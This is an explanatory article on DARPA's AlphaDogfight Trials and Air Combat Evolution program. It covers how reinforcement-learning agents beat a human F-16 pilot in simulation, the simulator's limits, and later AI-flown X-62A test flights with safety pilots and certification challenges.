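# Tyler Rogoway and The War Zone on DARPA's AI dogfighting programs

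## What were the AlphaDogfight Trials, and who wrote The War Zone's reports on them?

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a contest between artificial intelligence (AI) programs that flew simulated fighter jets. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran the contest from late 2019 to August 2020, and eight teams entered. On the last day, the winning program, from a small Maryland company, Heron Systems, won all five of its simulated duels against an experienced F-16 pilot. DARPA intended the trials as preparation for a larger program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which later put AI in control of a real jet. The War Zone (TWZ), the defense news site that Tyler Rogoway edits, covered both.

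### The War Zone's writers

Rogoway is the site's editor-in-chief and, according to TWZ's staff page, *The Team*, created the defense site Foxtrot Alpha before developing TWZ. Foxtrot Alpha was a section of the car site Jalopnik. Adweek reported that Rogoway moved from there to The Drive, another car site, which still included TWZ in 2020. Rogoway has long written about drones and air combat. In the essay *The Alarming Case of the USAF's Mysteriously Missing Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles*, Rogoway asked why the US Air Force appeared to have passed over pilotless aircraft that could replace its tactical fighters.

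People other than Tyler Rogoway wrote The War Zone's main reports on the trials and on ACE. Joseph Trevithick, the deputy editor, wrote *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* on August 20, 2020, the day of the final. Soon afterwards, Cmdr. Colin Price considered what the AI had done better than a human pilot could in a guest analysis, *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*. Thomas Newdick, a staff writer, wrote *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* in March 2021. Trevithick wrote *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* in 2024, once there were real flights to report.

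Price's article is the easiest of these to misattribute to Rogoway, because it closes with Rogoway's email address as the editor's contact and includes an unsigned editor's note that calls the outcome of the trials "stunning." An editor who publishes an article doesn't necessarily share its views, especially when the writer is a guest, as Price was. One adjective in an unsigned note is also weak evidence of what Rogoway thought the trials proved. Rogoway's opinions on AI-flown aircraft therefore have to come from articles that Rogoway signed.

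### Why DARPA chose dogfighting

A dogfight, or within-visual-range combat, is close combat between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. Pilots train for it by practicing standard turns and position changes called basic fighter maneuvers (BFM). The military often uses that term for dogfighting itself, according to Popular Science's report on the trials.

Such fights have become uncommon. The Daily Beast's *Inside the Wild Finale of DARPA's Simulated Drone Dogfights* (2020) reported that US fighters had shot down 58 enemy planes since the Vietnam War, a little more than one a year, including missile kills. *The Future of Air Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, describes the one-on-one gun duel as increasingly obsolete because longer-ranged sensors and missiles have for decades moved air combat beyond visual range.

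When DARPA announced ACE in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), it acknowledged that dogfights "should be rare in the future" but gave two reasons for starting with them. First, a dogfight makes a good test case because it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do, even though the motion of two maneuvering jets is highly nonlinear. Second, new fighter pilots learn air combat maneuvers as soon as they can take off, navigate and land, and DARPA described this training as a crucible for their performance and for trust. Software that passed the same test might earn some of the same trust. Col. Dan Javorsek, the former F-16 pilot who managed the trials and ACE at DARPA, told Popular Science that projects elsewhere had fixated on long-range combat, "which is not the first thing we do with our pilots."

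Trust mattered because of the job DARPA had in mind for the pilot. DARPA's program page for ACE describes a hierarchy in which a person may decide the overall strategy, select the targets and choose the weapon, while the software handles the details of maneuver. The pilot would become a mission commander, directing several uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit while software also flew the pilot's own jet. Javorsek called this role "battle manager." A pilot who keeps checking whether the software is about to make a mistake cannot do that job, so ACE set out to measure and calibrate pilots' trust as well as to improve the software.

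When DARPA (2019) named the eight teams that October, it described the trials as related to ACE but not formally part of it. Their immediate purpose was to find developers, including ones who had never worked for the Pentagon, before DARPA asked for proposals for ACE. There was no prize money, but Javorsek called the fight against a human pilot the "grand prize."

### The first two trials

The eight teams came from Aurora Flight Sciences (a Boeing company), EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Each had to build an agent, an AI program that observes the state of the fight and issues flight and weapon commands. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), in Laurel, Maryland, supplied everything else. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, by DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), is the organizers' account of how the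 trials worked. APL built an arena around JSBSim, an open-source model of flight dynamics. Two aircraft could fight there much faster than real time, so an agent could complete a great many practice fights between events.

The first trial took place in November 2019, as Trevithick reported. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (April 2020) gives the dates as November 19 to 21, and DeMay and colleagues also have the trial starting on November 19. DARPA's announcement of the result, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), mistakenly puts the trial in October 2019.

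That first event was an exhibition without rankings, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials Competition, Final Round* (2020). Javorsek told Popular Science that many of the agents flew into the ground, or would forget about the opponent and "just drive off in some direction." By the second trial, on January 28 to 30, 2020, Javorsek saw behavior that looked like dogfighting. But Lt. Col. Justin Mock, an F-16 pilot who watched the early trials, said in a video that The Daily Beast quoted that the better agents coped with predictable adversaries but struggled with any that "did something even just a little different."

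In the first trial, the teams flew a simulated F-15C, using a publicly available, unclassified model. From the second trial on, they flew a simulated F-16. DARPA said it switched because the F-16 fitted the plans for ACE better and because changing aircraft would show that the approach was not tied to one jet.

DARPA had planned to hold the final near Las Vegas, with a live audience of Air Force fighter pilots at Nellis Air Force Base. Because of the pandemic, it postponed the event to August and moved it online. The delay gave the teams extra months of work and an additional round in May 2020. In that round, they submitted their agents to APL, and the agents fought one another for the first time instead of APL's adversaries.

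### The final event, August 18–20, 2020

On the first day, each of the eight teams flew against five adversaries that APL had written. DeMay and colleagues described APL's adversaries as a ladder of difficulty. The easiest, "Zombie," flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile, and did not react to its opponent. The next agents up followed a few simple rules of pursuit. Scripted agents ranked higher still, and they recognized the state of the fight and picked a response to suit it. One of these could slow down sharply when it detected an opponent closing from behind, so that the opponent overshot.

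APL produced its most capable adversaries by reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error with a numerical reward for good outcomes. Each new agent practiced against a pool of its own earlier versions, facing the stronger ones more often. Once it won a large enough share of these fights, APL's system added a copy of it to the pool and began training the next version. DeMay and colleagues explained that APL kept old versions because a mix of opponents stops the agent from specializing against a single style, and because opponents of similar skill keep it improving. APL also started its agents on easier tasks and gradually moved them up to the full dogfight. It gave its adversaries to the teams before the first trial and kept updating them, so the teams had steadily harder opponents to train against.

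The teams competed in a round-robin on the second day, and the top four advanced to the third. In the first semifinal, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2 over 20 engagements, so at least five ended without a kill. Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2 in the other semifinal, then beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. Aviation Today (2020) listed the rest of the finishing order as Aurora, PhysicsAI, SoarTech, Georgia Tech Research Institute, EpiSci and Perspecta Labs.

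Trevithick called Heron's victory in the final a major upset. That description fits the companies' sizes, since Heron had just 30 employees, but not their rankings. DeMay and colleagues report that Heron entered the last day ranked first and Lockheed Martin second. The Daily Beast reported that Heron had 213 kills and 16 losses on Thursday, but those figures must cover more than one day, because Heron's semifinal and final together yielded only 33 kills.

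The human opponent was identified only by the call sign "Banger". Banger flew F-16s for the District of Columbia Air National Guard, had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had recently graduated from the Air Force Weapons School's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Banger was a strong choice, but was only one pilot. Banger sat at APL wearing a virtual reality headset. The laboratory had designed the display, with advice from current and former pilots, to match the information the agent received.

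The two sides fought five times, using only guns. Each fight began with neither side at an advantage, and the altitude varied between fights. Heron's agent won 5–0, and Banger never hit it. Most of the fights ended at or soon after the merge, when the two approaching fighters meet. The agent was very accurate with its gun there. It often fired while the jets were still pointing at each other, a shot that training rules forbid. Banger began with standard F-16 tactics, changed approach as the rounds went on, and lasted longer each time. In the fifth fight, Banger survived the early merges by maneuvering hard out of the plane of the turn, but still lost.

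Trevithick published a cautious report the same day, under a headline that included "flawless victory." Trevithick wrote that it was notable that Heron's software had gone "toe-to-toe" with a real Air Force fighter pilot and come out undefeated, but that it remained to be seen whether live flight tests would turn out the same way. It was also unclear to Trevithick how the result would affect ACE itself. Javorsek told reporters that even a perfect, finished system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-15 or F-16.

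Trevithick also cautioned that AI air combat might already be more advanced than the trials showed. The report offers no evidence of anything better, so this is best read as a warning against taking a public, unclassified contest for the whole field. Trevithick had grounds for the warning, because the Air Force was already working on Skyborg, a program for autonomous drones, and the Air Force Research Laboratory had a separate project that it hoped would have a drone ready to fight a crewed fighter in 2021.

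## Why did the AI win 5–0, and how much does that prove?

Heron's agent won mainly because of its aim. It could keep its jet's nose pointed at an oncoming opponent in the few seconds before the two aircraft passed each other, and the simulator scored that as a gun hit. The result is good evidence that software could outshoot an experienced F-16 pilot under those rules. It is much weaker evidence about real air combat, because the simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position at every moment and didn't model bullets or sensor errors.

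### How the teams trained their agents

An agent trained by reinforcement learning starts by issuing more or less random commands. Over many practice fights, the training software adjusts the agent's neural network to make commands that led to a high reward more likely. Progress can be slow at first. A week before the first trial, Heron still "had agents that weren't very good at flying at all," Ben Bell, its lead engineer for machine learning, said in remarks reported by Tech Monitor.

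Host reports in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* that Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president of research, attributed the win to the company's use of reinforcement learning for everything from moving the controls to choosing tactics. Some rivals relied on expert systems, which follow rules that people write, and others on a hybrid with several layers.

Bell also pointed to the variety of Heron's practice opponents. The company built a league of agents with different rewards and network designs, and the final agent trained against 102 of them. That would have helped against unfamiliar opponents, which Lt. Col. Justin Mock had identified as a weakness in the early trials.

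Heron also chose to have its agent issue commands only about 10 times a second, when most rivals seemed to use about 50. Aviation Today reported that Bell told an online audience the slower rate made the flying smoother. It also meant that when the agent lined up a shot, it had to be on a path that would keep the opponent in its sights for the next few seconds. These explanations come from the winning company, without any comparison showing how much each choice contributed.

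Heron's agent is sometimes credited with four billion dogfights, or about 12 years of combat experience. That can't be right as stated, because it would mean about ten dogfights a second. Twelve years of flying at ten commands a second comes to nearly four billion commands, so the figure probably refers to commands rather than dogfights.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's runner-up in much more detail. That agent flew in the same simulator as the one that beat Banger. An agent there could observe its own jet's position, motion, orientation, fuel and thrust. It could also observe the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and "health," a score that gun hits reduced. None of these values included sensor error. The agent controlled the ailerons (which roll the jet), the elevator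 (which pitches it), the rudder and the throttle.

The simulator's reward depended only on the damage an agent inflicted. An untrained agent inflicts almost none, so it gets almost no signal about how to improve. Lockheed Martin's team therefore used reward shaping, which adds rewards for steps toward the goal. Its agent gained points for aiming at the opponent or getting behind it, and lost points for flying too low or letting the opponent take aim. The team trained three networks with different mixes of these rewards. One maneuvered to get behind the opponent, in a position the opponent could not escape. Another took aggressive shots at close range, and the third fired more cautiously and evaded more. A fourth network chose among them ten times a second. It took up to a week to train, and the other three took up to a month.

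DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages unintended behavior. A related problem may have hurt Lockheed Martin in the final. During training, the team had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten so that fights would last longer and its shooting networks would get more practice with the gun. Pope and colleagues suspect that this taught the agent to prioritize its next position over immediate damage. Against Heron's agent, it seemed to break off its attacks inside 800 feet, while Heron's kept coming head-on. Lockheed Martin's agent landed 7% more shots, but from farther away, where each did less damage. In most of the fights, it did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange.

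### What counted as a gun hit

The simulator fired no bullets. An aircraft took damage whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from the opponent's nose. Pope and colleagues give the damage per second at a distance of *d* feet as

(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

The formula gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it descended below 1,000 feet. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

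The cone reached only one degree to either side of the jet's nose, so even at 3,000 feet the target had to be within about 52 feet of the line straight ahead. Keeping a maneuvering fighter there takes precise flying, but this was still easier than firing a real gun, because bullets take time to arrive and a pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, described the simulated weapon as essentially a laser beam.

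The rules also suited an agent that flew straight at its opponent. Close shots did the most damage, and Pope and colleagues list only gunfire and low altitude as ways to lose, so nothing in those rules would have trained an agent to avoid a collision.

### Price's three reasons

In the guest analysis for The War Zone, Price counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent over the five fights and none by Banger. Price listed the agent's advantages as accurate head-on shots, efficient use of energy, and the ability to keep turning hard.

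The head-on shots, which pilots call forward-quarter gun shots, mattered most because most of the fights ended at or soon after the merge. To take one, a pilot has to judge the target's plane of motion, its range and how far ahead to aim, while avoiding a collision. Price estimated that the chance lasts about three seconds. It could be shorter in the simulator, where two jets flying at 400 knots each would close from 3,000 feet to 500 in just under two seconds. Price considered this a low-probability shot for a human. The agent made it several times, and it didn't have to divide its attention between aiming and staying alive.

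Training rules forbid such shots, so most pilots also have no habit of taking them as they approach the merge. Banger said afterwards that the agent was free of the rules and habits that Air Force pilots learn in training. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that these include a minimum separation of 500 feet. Some of the agent's advantage therefore came from practicing a tactic that Banger's training had ruled out.

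The energy Price refers to is a jet's speed and altitude, which a pilot can trade for each other. A hard turn increases drag and slows the jet, so a pilot who loses too much speed early has little left for the next turn. Modern fly-by-wire jets give little physical feel for this, so even a skilled pilot has to keep checking the instruments. Software can track speed and altitude continuously. Price wrote that an AI "would most likely never bleed airspeed or altitude excessively." This was a pilot's judgment from watching the fights, not a measurement.

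There is some evidence against that judgment. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent could generally gain and keep the better position whenever it survived the first exchange with Heron's. This is the losing team's account, but it suggests that Heron's agent was better at shooting than at a long maneuvering fight. The short fights against Banger offer little evidence either way, though in the fifth and longest, Heron's agent eventually got behind Banger and scored the kill from there.

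Price's remaining advantage was freedom from the physical strain of hard turns. In that last fight, both jets spent a long time circling at 9 g, which means that their wings were producing lift equal to nine times the aircraft's weight. When two jets circle like this, the one that turns faster brings its nose around to the other. In a level turn,

turn rate = g√(n² − 1) / V

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), n is the load in multiples of g, and V is the speed. The formula subtracts 1 because some of the lift has to hold the jet up, and only the rest pulls it around the circle.

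For a jet flying at 206 meters per second (400 knots) and pulling 9 g, the formula gives a turn rate of 9.81 × √80 / 206, which is 0.43 radians per second, or about 24 degrees per second. At 7 g and the same speed, the rate is about 19 degrees per second. The jet at 9 g completes a full circle in about 15 seconds, and by then the jet at 7 g is about 80 degrees behind. If physical strain had forced Banger to ease off from 9 g to 7 g, that gap could have decided the fight.

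Human tolerance for g-forces, which Rogoway had raised in 2016 as a limit on crewed fighters, cannot explain the 5–0 score. Banger was in a simulator and felt no g-forces, as Price acknowledged. Heron's agent also stayed within the F-16's limits, so it could not pull more g than Banger's jet could. In a real aircraft, the strain would have mattered. Price once held 9 g in a centrifuge for about 30 seconds, tensing the legs and abdomen to avoid blacking out, and then went home to take a nap.

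### What the simulation left out

Most importantly, the contest left out uncertainty about the opponent. Mock, who co-hosted the final, called the agent's aiming "superhuman" but cautioned that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in real combat. DeMay and colleagues also list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features.

Banger's headset made up for some of this. An icon pointed toward the opponent when it was out of view, and the display flashed red when the agent was scoring hits. But Banger had to read a display and then move the controls, while the agent received exact numbers that it could turn directly into commands. In the CSBA analysis, Christopher Bassler argues that perfect data made each close-range kill a matter of reaction time, which inherently favors an AI. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, a DARPA program manager, told Aerospace America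 in July 2026 that the agents that later flew a modified F-16 for DARPA also had "perfect" information.

The contest also left out most of what pilots must consider in combat. Hunt, in *Welcome to the future of air combat*, an analysis for the Royal Aeronautical Society, notes that neither side had missiles, radar or a wingman, or faced any other threat. There were no rules of engagement, so neither had to decide whether it was allowed to fire. Hunt argues that the agent only had to deal with the next five to ten seconds, and that flying this way would be "horrendously dangerous" in a battle with many aircraft. Banger mostly avoided shots that used up energy and were unlikely to hit, and tried to control the longer fight. This is sensible when a second enemy may be nearby, but it didn't help in a duel that usually ended at the first pass.

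Javorsek, DARPA's manager for the trials, worried that the agent's advantage might come from the simulator. In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), he suggested that the AI could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. This is a real risk because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward in the simulator, even if the trick depends on an error in the flight model. Javorsek mentioned "some peculiar behaviors" in the fights but did not identify a particular trick.

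Lockheed Martin's team found that its agent's outputs differed by about a millionth when the same network ran on different types of graphics processor. At 50 commands a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places in training. This was a rounding problem and not an exploit, but a real F-16 will differ from its simulation by far more than a millionth. In Thomas Newdick's 2021 report for TWZ, Javorsek said that earlier efforts had proved "brittle" in the move to the real world because some solutions relied too heavily on digital artifacts.

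Five fights against one pilot is also a small sample. An agent that won 55% of such fights in the long run would still win five in a row about one time in 20. The score alone therefore can't establish how large the agent's advantage was, but a narrow advantage is unlikely because the agent employed its gun 15 times and Banger never did. Pope and colleagues report a less famous result that also makes a narrow advantage unlikely, a 5–0 win by Lockheed Martin's agent over a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Luck is unlikely to explain both sweeps, but they took place in the same simulator, so its limits apply to both. Banger's improvement from fight to fight also suggests that a pilot with more time to practice against the agent might have done better.

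### How pilots and other experts judged the result

Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, dismissed the contest as "totally AI theater" in FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. She suspected that DARPA had chosen dogfighting because it was cool and relatively easy to program. She valued this kind of development work but wanted DARPA to set much harder tests. Ian McCulloh, chief data scientist at Accenture Federal Services, called the "theater" label an oversimplification and expected the result to encourage useful research. He agreed that the result did not show algorithms were ready to take over the cockpit.

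Lt. Col. Jesse Breau, an F-16 pilot, and two co-authors later wrote in an essay for Aerospace America that AI pilots excel at black-and-white problems in a simulator, while real air combat has many gray areas that seem likely to require human judgment.

Price had anticipated much of this criticism, writing that the agent's perfect information and the lack of rules of engagement were "not inconsequential details," and that giving a real aircraft the necessary sensors and data would be a large job. But Price thought pilots who scoffed at the artificial rules would miss how well the agent aimed, shot and managed its energy within them. These skills could also be useful with other weapons, because a pilot goes through much the same process to fire a missile as to fire a gun. Price was "pretty confident" that an AI with the same cockpit data as a pilot could take a valid missile shot faster, and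 therefore wanted AI in the cockpit to help with weapons. Price pointed out that the F/A-18's flight-control software already refuses or alters commands that could make the jet lose control.

Price's argument is stronger for aiming than for energy. The gun counts clearly show the agent's accuracy, which also struck Mock, another experienced pilot. The claim about missiles depends on the AI having only the data a pilot has in the cockpit, which the trials did not test.

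Javorsek drew both modest and sweeping conclusions from the same result. Javorsek said in DARPA's announcement that the AI had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment," and told Fortune's Aaron Pressman that the result had "plenty of caveats and disclaimers." Seven months later, in the conference slides *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (2021), Javorsek called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance would lose to an adversary who had it. That may turn out to be true, but the trials are little evidence for it. No AI-assisted pilot took part, and the agent that beat Banger had better data about its opponent than any real fighter's sensors could provide.

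## What happened when AI agents flew real jets?

In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents broke none of the training rules, and the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the fights. This is good evidence that the Air Force can test such agents safely in a real jet. DARPA and the Air Force declined to say who won, so the flights are poor evidence that the agents fought better than people.

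### DARPA's original plan

DARPA planned for the agents to fight first in simulation, then fly small drones, and finally fly full-size jets in 2023. DARPA (2020) explained this plan when it hired five developers for ACE: Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and PhysicsAI. Their agents would have to fight in pairs as well as alone. Lockheed Martin, the runner-up in the AlphaDogfight Trials, instead worked alongside Dynetics on ways to evaluate how well the agents' skills would scale to larger battles.

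DARPA chose the L-39 Albatros, a military trainer, as the full-size jet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Calspan awarded DARPA Air Combat Evolution contract* (2020) put the cost of adapting it at $14.1 million over four years. The contractor, Calspan, would fit up to four L-39s with controls that software could operate, and fly them over Lake Ontario. DARPA scheduled one-on-one fights for early 2023, two-on-one for that summer and two-on-two for late 2024. But a DARPA spokesman said in September 2020 that the jets could still end up being F-16s, according to Host's *Pentagon plans AI dogfight competition with full-scale aircraft starting in late 2022*.

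Phase 1 built on the trials with simulated fights in February 2021, in which pairs of AI-controlled F-16s fought a single enemy aircraft. DARPA also added a missile for longer-range targets. Thomas Newdick covered these fights for TWZ that March. Each agent now had to avoid shooting its partner, a problem none had faced in the trials. Javorsek, who still ran ACE at the time, said the fights let DARPA assess how agents handled restrictions on where they could fire. He considered this especially important for battles that would also include a crewed fighter.

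In July 2021, Newdick reported that Shield AI, a San Diego company that makes software for flying military aircraft without a remote pilot, had bought Heron. In the article, The War Zone's *AI That Bested Air Force Pilot In "Digital Dogfights" Headed For L-39*, Heron confirmed that it would put its software in an L-39 "in the near future." By then, Heron had made more than 70 test flights with real drones, in which its software followed virtual waypoints and performed some dynamic maneuvers. Newdick noted that some people had doubted the technology could work outside a simulator, and wrote that the two companies now had the chance to show that it could.

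Ryan Tseng of Shield AI also used the sale to warn about China, saying that it was "already showing comparable results" and that putting Heron's work into the next US fighter must therefore be a national security priority. Tseng was referring to Chinese reports that Joseph Trevithick had covered a month earlier in The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights*. In those reports, a top Chinese pilot narrowly beat an AI opponent in a simulator, then lost to the same tactics in the next session. Trevithick cautioned that all of this came from the state-controlled Global Times, which was citing the Chinese military's newspaper. The reports are thin evidence of how good China's agents are, and they concern only simulators.

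### Why the aircraft changed

The first real jet that ACE's agents flew was the X-62A, also called VISTA, rather than an L-39. The X-62A belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California and had recently received an upgrade that let outside software control it. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who had taken over as ACE's manager, said the jet allowed the program to skip the small drones and go straight to a full-size aircraft, which saved "a year or more."

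That explains why DARPA skipped the drones. DARPA did not mention the L-39 in the announcement, so its reason for dropping that jet is less certain. The most likely reason is that the agents had learned to fly a simulated F-16, and the X-62A is an F-16. The L-39 handles differently, and Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* reported that Calspan's work on it had to start with a model of the aircraft's performance. The agents would then have needed to learn to fight in it. Calspan remained part of ACE because it also had a contract to support the X-62A.

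### Measuring pilots' trust

Researchers at the University of Iowa did much of ACE's work on trust in the L-29 Delfin, a different trainer from the L-39. According to Newdick's March 2021 report, a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as the AI directed, so for the test pilot in the other seat it was as if the AI were flying. Sensors in the cockpit recorded the test pilot's physiological responses.

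Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, reported an experiment of this kind with nine pilots. Each managed a wider mission while an autonomous agent handled a dogfight. The researchers recorded when pilots switched the autonomy off, how much they looked over to check on it, and how hard they were working. They found that these measures could indicate trust during the flight, instead of afterwards in a questionnaire. But the researchers could not yet tell whether a pilot's trust was too high, too low or about right. This gap is significant because a pilot who rarely checks the software behaves the same way whether or not it deserves that confidence.

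In a later experiment, reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helped pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and their other tasks. With the system, pilots performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload. ACE paid for part of this research. The agents only appeared to be in control of the aircraft, however, so the experiment doesn't show how far pilots should trust a real agent.

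### How an agent flies the X-62A

The Air Force has long used the X-62A to imitate other aircraft. Its software calculates how the imitated aircraft would respond to a command, then moves the X-62A's controls to produce the same motion. Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024) calls this software the Model Following Algorithm.

Agents fly the jet through the same system. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, explained in a DARPA video that an agent sends commands as if to a simulated model of the aircraft. The agent can therefore keep issuing the kind of commands it learned in training, and the jet's software turns them into real movements. Trevithick's April 2024 report for TWZ quoted Harris and also described the "safety trips" that limit what an agent can do. They keep the jet within a permitted range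 of flight conditions, help it avoid the ground and other aircraft, and restrict the use of weapons.

The safety pilots are the last safeguard and can disengage the AI at any time. Defense News reported that two pilots rode in the X-62A during the dogfights, monitoring its systems and switching between agents to compare them.

These protections also sped up the work, because teams did not have to prove each new version of an agent safe on its own. An official from the Air Force Research Laboratory's own AI project said in Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* that the safety trips let the team fly an agent, update it and fly the new version within hours.

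### From the first flights to a dogfight

The first AI flights took place from December 1 to 16, 2022. Edwards Air Force Base counted 12, including some for the laboratory's project, which practiced combat beyond visual range. ACE's agents, from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, practiced dogfighting against simulated opponents. Hefron said the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results." DARPA did not describe the differences, which bear directly on Javorsek's earlier worry that an agent might depend on quirks of its simulator.

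The agents also had to learn rules that had not applied in 2020. Defense News reported that the simulator agents had no training in the rules for combat practice or in safety limits, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. An agent that won by flying straight at its opponent while shooting would have been unacceptable with people in both aircraft.

By September 2023, the X-62A had made 21 test flights for ACE, and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Trevithick reported that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. Hefron and Col. James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Defense News that the team had learned to load new software quickly, sometimes while the jet was in the air. Although the number of changed lines indicates how fast the team worked, it doesn't measure how much the agents improved.

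The dogfights took place over two weeks that September. The X-62A began with defensive maneuvers, so the team could build confidence in its safety, then moved on to attacking. Finally, the two jets flew at each other nose to nose. In some fights the X-62A started at a disadvantage. Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said that the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet "at 1,200 miles per hour." This was probably their closing speed, which would put each jet at a plausible 600 mph. At that rate they would have covered the 2,000 feet between them in just over a second. The distance was still four times the training minimum of 500 feet.

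### What the dogfights showed

The clearest result was about safety. In the Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) wrote that during the dogfights the test pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. A speaker in DARPA's video said there were no violations of the training rules. This was a real achievement for software that had learned by trial and error, in a kind of flying that regularly kills human pilots in training.

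Two weeks of flying is too short to reveal rare failures. Neither the Air Force nor DARPA said how often the automatic safety trips intervened. That figure would help show how much of the good behavior came from the agents themselves.

The flights did not establish who was the better fighter. Hefron and Valpiani would not say how many times the X-62A had won, and Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reported that officials cited "national security" as the reason. Hefron added that asking who won missed some of the testing's nuance. That is fair, because the team was comparing several agents from several starting positions, which a single score would have lumped together. But without scores, nobody outside the program can judge how well the agents fought.

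Some web pages mistakenly fill in the missing result of the real flights with the 5–0 score from 2020. DARPA's video on the X-62A mentions AI agents winning five out of five fights against people, but Defense News clarified that those fights took place in the simulator.

Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's co-founder and president, told The War Zone in April 2024 that "we win 99.9% of engagements with our fighter jet AI pilot." Trevithick quoted this company claim about its own product in the report on the X-62A. In the quoted remarks, Tseng does not identify the opponents or give the number of fights. Observing a rate of one loss in a thousand takes at least a thousand fights, and the X-62A had made only 21 flights for ACE by September 2023, so his figure almost certainly comes mainly from simulation.

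The best public evidence that agents have beaten people in later tests comes from the Associated Press. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reported that some of the AI versions in testing were "already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat." The AP's reporter watched the X-62A fly on May 2, 2024 with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in the front seat. Over about an hour, the jet flew at more than 550 mph, pulled 5 g and came within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16. There had been about two dozen similar flights since the previous September.

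Copp's statement is more credible than Tseng's figure because it came from a news agency with access to the test team, but it is much vaguer and gives no score or named source. Copp said only that some versions were winning, so others may have been losing. Kendall said after landing that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he also said that humans would always oversee their use. One smooth flight is a weak basis for that much trust, because the X-62A was not choosing real targets.

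### The certification problem

Even after good test flights, the Air Force cannot put an agent in an ordinary combat jet until an authority certifies that the aircraft and its software are safe enough to fly. Valpiani said in the DARPA video that there was no civil or military pathway "to certify machine learning agents for flight critical systems."

Older kinds of autonomy are easier to certify. Daniela Rus, an MIT computer scientist whose laboratory worked on ACE, explained that experts write them as "if-then" rules. An engineer can read such a rule, work out when it will apply and test it. The behavior of an agent that has learned from practice depends instead on a great many numbers in a neural network, and its developers may not be able to explain why it turned left in one fight and right in the next. They can test it in millions of simulated fights, but it might still give a dangerous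 command in a slightly different situation. Valpiani said problems of "understandability and verification" were holding the field back.

The X-62A gets around this problem because its safety trips and two pilots can stop an agent, so the Air Force does not have to understand everything the agent might do. A drone has no pilots on board, so its automatic safety trips would have to be much more reliable. That makes the trips at least as important to future aircraft as the agents' skill. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Test Pilot School tested improved safety trips on the X-62A in April 2026.

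### AI piloting in 2025 and 2026

Since Kendall's flight, the X-62A's agents have taken on tasks other than dogfighting. In late 2025, an agent evaded a surface-to-air missile after a warning, without any action by the pilot. The missile was simulated, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reported more than 100 test points in this project. The company also tested software that monitored whether the agent behaved in the air as it had in simulation. This could help with certification, because it might detect when an agent meets conditions its training did not cover.

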